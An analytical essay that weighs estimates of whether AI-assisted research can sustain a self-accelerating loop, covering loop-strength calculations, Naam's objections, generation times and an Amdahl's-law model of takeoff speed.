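Progress can speed up without running away. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would keep accelerating by itself, without any growth in staff or computing. They multiply three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research from better AI × gain in AI from better methods

The acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1. They put the return to research at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. Effort therefore has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady. They estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the capabilities index by about 4.5 points.

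The paper has almost no direct evidence for the remaining number, which is how much each point adds to research. If each point added about 15%, the 4.5 points from a doubling in efficiency would roughly double research effort, and the loop could keep itself going. The best estimate comes from staff at Anthropic. If they went from no gain to working 4 times as fast while Claude improved by 16 points, each point added about 9%. A doubling in efficiency would then add less than 50% to research effort, giving the loop a strength of about 0.56, and progress would slow unless the company kept adding people or computers.

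People probably overestimate their own gains, so the true figure may be lower. But the calculation averages over the whole period, and recent models may add more per point than early ones did. Two of the paper's authors called the calculation "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026) and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. In Cunningham's formula, that would fit research staff's output rising by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points.

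METR's later result suggests that Naam's estimate is too low, at least for Anthropic. With a loop strength of 0.5, each unit of progress from other sources would make AI useful enough to produce another half a unit, which would produce another quarter, and so on. The total approaches 2 units, so the pace of progress would eventually double. If AI caused only 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the old pace, the strength would be about 0.4. A strength of 0.2 would raise the pace by only a quarter.

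None of these figures is above 1, but the calculation assumes that the loop has settled down. A doubling could equally be an early stage of a loop that is still getting stronger. That explanation will look much more likely if the pace keeps rising while staff and computing grow no faster than before.

### Naam's other objections

Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of how its own research staff use AI. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. A day's work might contain 32 such tasks. If a single failure ruined the day, a model would finish the day's work without help less than 1% of the time. If it could notice each failure and retry the task once, with the same chance of success, it would finish about 53% of the time. Noticing mistakes therefore matters more than speed for working alone.

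Naam contrasts this with METR's coding tests, in which Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than tests suggest. He admits that the tasks aren't comparable, and OpenAI's staff may well have given the models unusually awkward ones. His figures show that the models can't yet work alone for long, but they could still be useful to someone who steps in when they fail. METR found that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from models helping people in this way.

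He also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. The November report, which included unreleased models, weakens this objection. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump and otherwise steady progress.

His argument about diminishing returns has held up better. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each step in AI progress has cost more than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way diminishing returns could end an acceleration. If AI improves only one of two processes needed for training, the other soon takes up nearly all the computing. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

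### How long each generation takes

Even a strong feedback loop takes time, because each new model has to be built before it can help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, shows that growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero.

If every model is twice as capable as the last and each takes three months to build, capability grows 16-fold in a year. If capability still doubles with each model, but the first takes three months and each of the others takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many models would be finished within six months. In an intermediate case, each model takes three months but the improvements grow, from 2-fold to 4-fold to 8-fold and so on. Capability then grows about 1,000-fold in the first year and faster still in the second, but it never becomes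 infinite.

Training runs take weeks or months, and developers need time to test the models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. That is quick, but it is unclear from the reports whether each model helped build the next.

### What separates fast forecasts from slow ones

Much of the disagreement comes down to three assumptions, and Amdahl's law can hold all of them if we add one term:

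speed-up = 1 / (slow share × experiments needed + thinking share / thinking speed)

The new term, experiments needed, represents the machines' data efficiency relative to people's. It is 1 if the machines need as many experiments as people do to learn the same thing, and 10 if they need ten times as many. Thinking speed depends on how well copies pool their work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, or roughly a hundredfold. Thinking might run 100 times faster if all the copies do different and useful things, but only 10 times faster if they often repeat one another.

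| Slow share | Experiments needed, compared with people | Thinking speed | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Same | 10 | 3.6 |
| 20% | Same | 100 | 4.8 |
| 2% | Same | 10 | 8.5 |
| 2% | Same | 100 | 34 |
| 20% | Half as many | 100 | 9.3 |
| 20% | Ten times as many | 100 | 0.5 |

Pooling makes little difference when a fifth of the work is slow, but a large one when slow steps are rare. Data efficiency can matter even more. In the last row, machines that think 100 times faster than people still take twice as long to finish, because they need ten times as many slow experiments and have to run them one after another. If they could run ten at once, as AI researchers with enough computers can, they would finish nearly 5 times as fast as people.

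People who expect a fast takeoff assume that AI research has few slow steps, that its results are easy to check and that copies of an AI can divide up the work. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that AI research will be automated from end to end. Zvi thinks there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, though in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research that year at less than half.

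People who expect slower progress argue that AIs would still have to wait for scarce computers to run experiments on large models and for people to choose the goals, and that a thousand copies of an AI may all have the same idea. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also questions the common view that AI that is superhuman at everything would soon follow automated AI research. An AI could become very good at improving training programs without learning to run a hospital, which may require experience that takes years to collect.

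Forecasters should therefore make separate forecasts for different kinds of work. For programming, mathematics and the parts of AI research with quick tests, they can reasonably assume that progress will continue at about twice its old pace and may speed up further. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which proved too low. For drug development or education, forecasters should first ask how much of the work is waiting for people, cells or institutions, and how many attempts a machine would need. Without evidence on both, multiplying the number of AI copies by their thinking speed gives almost no idea of how fast the field will move.
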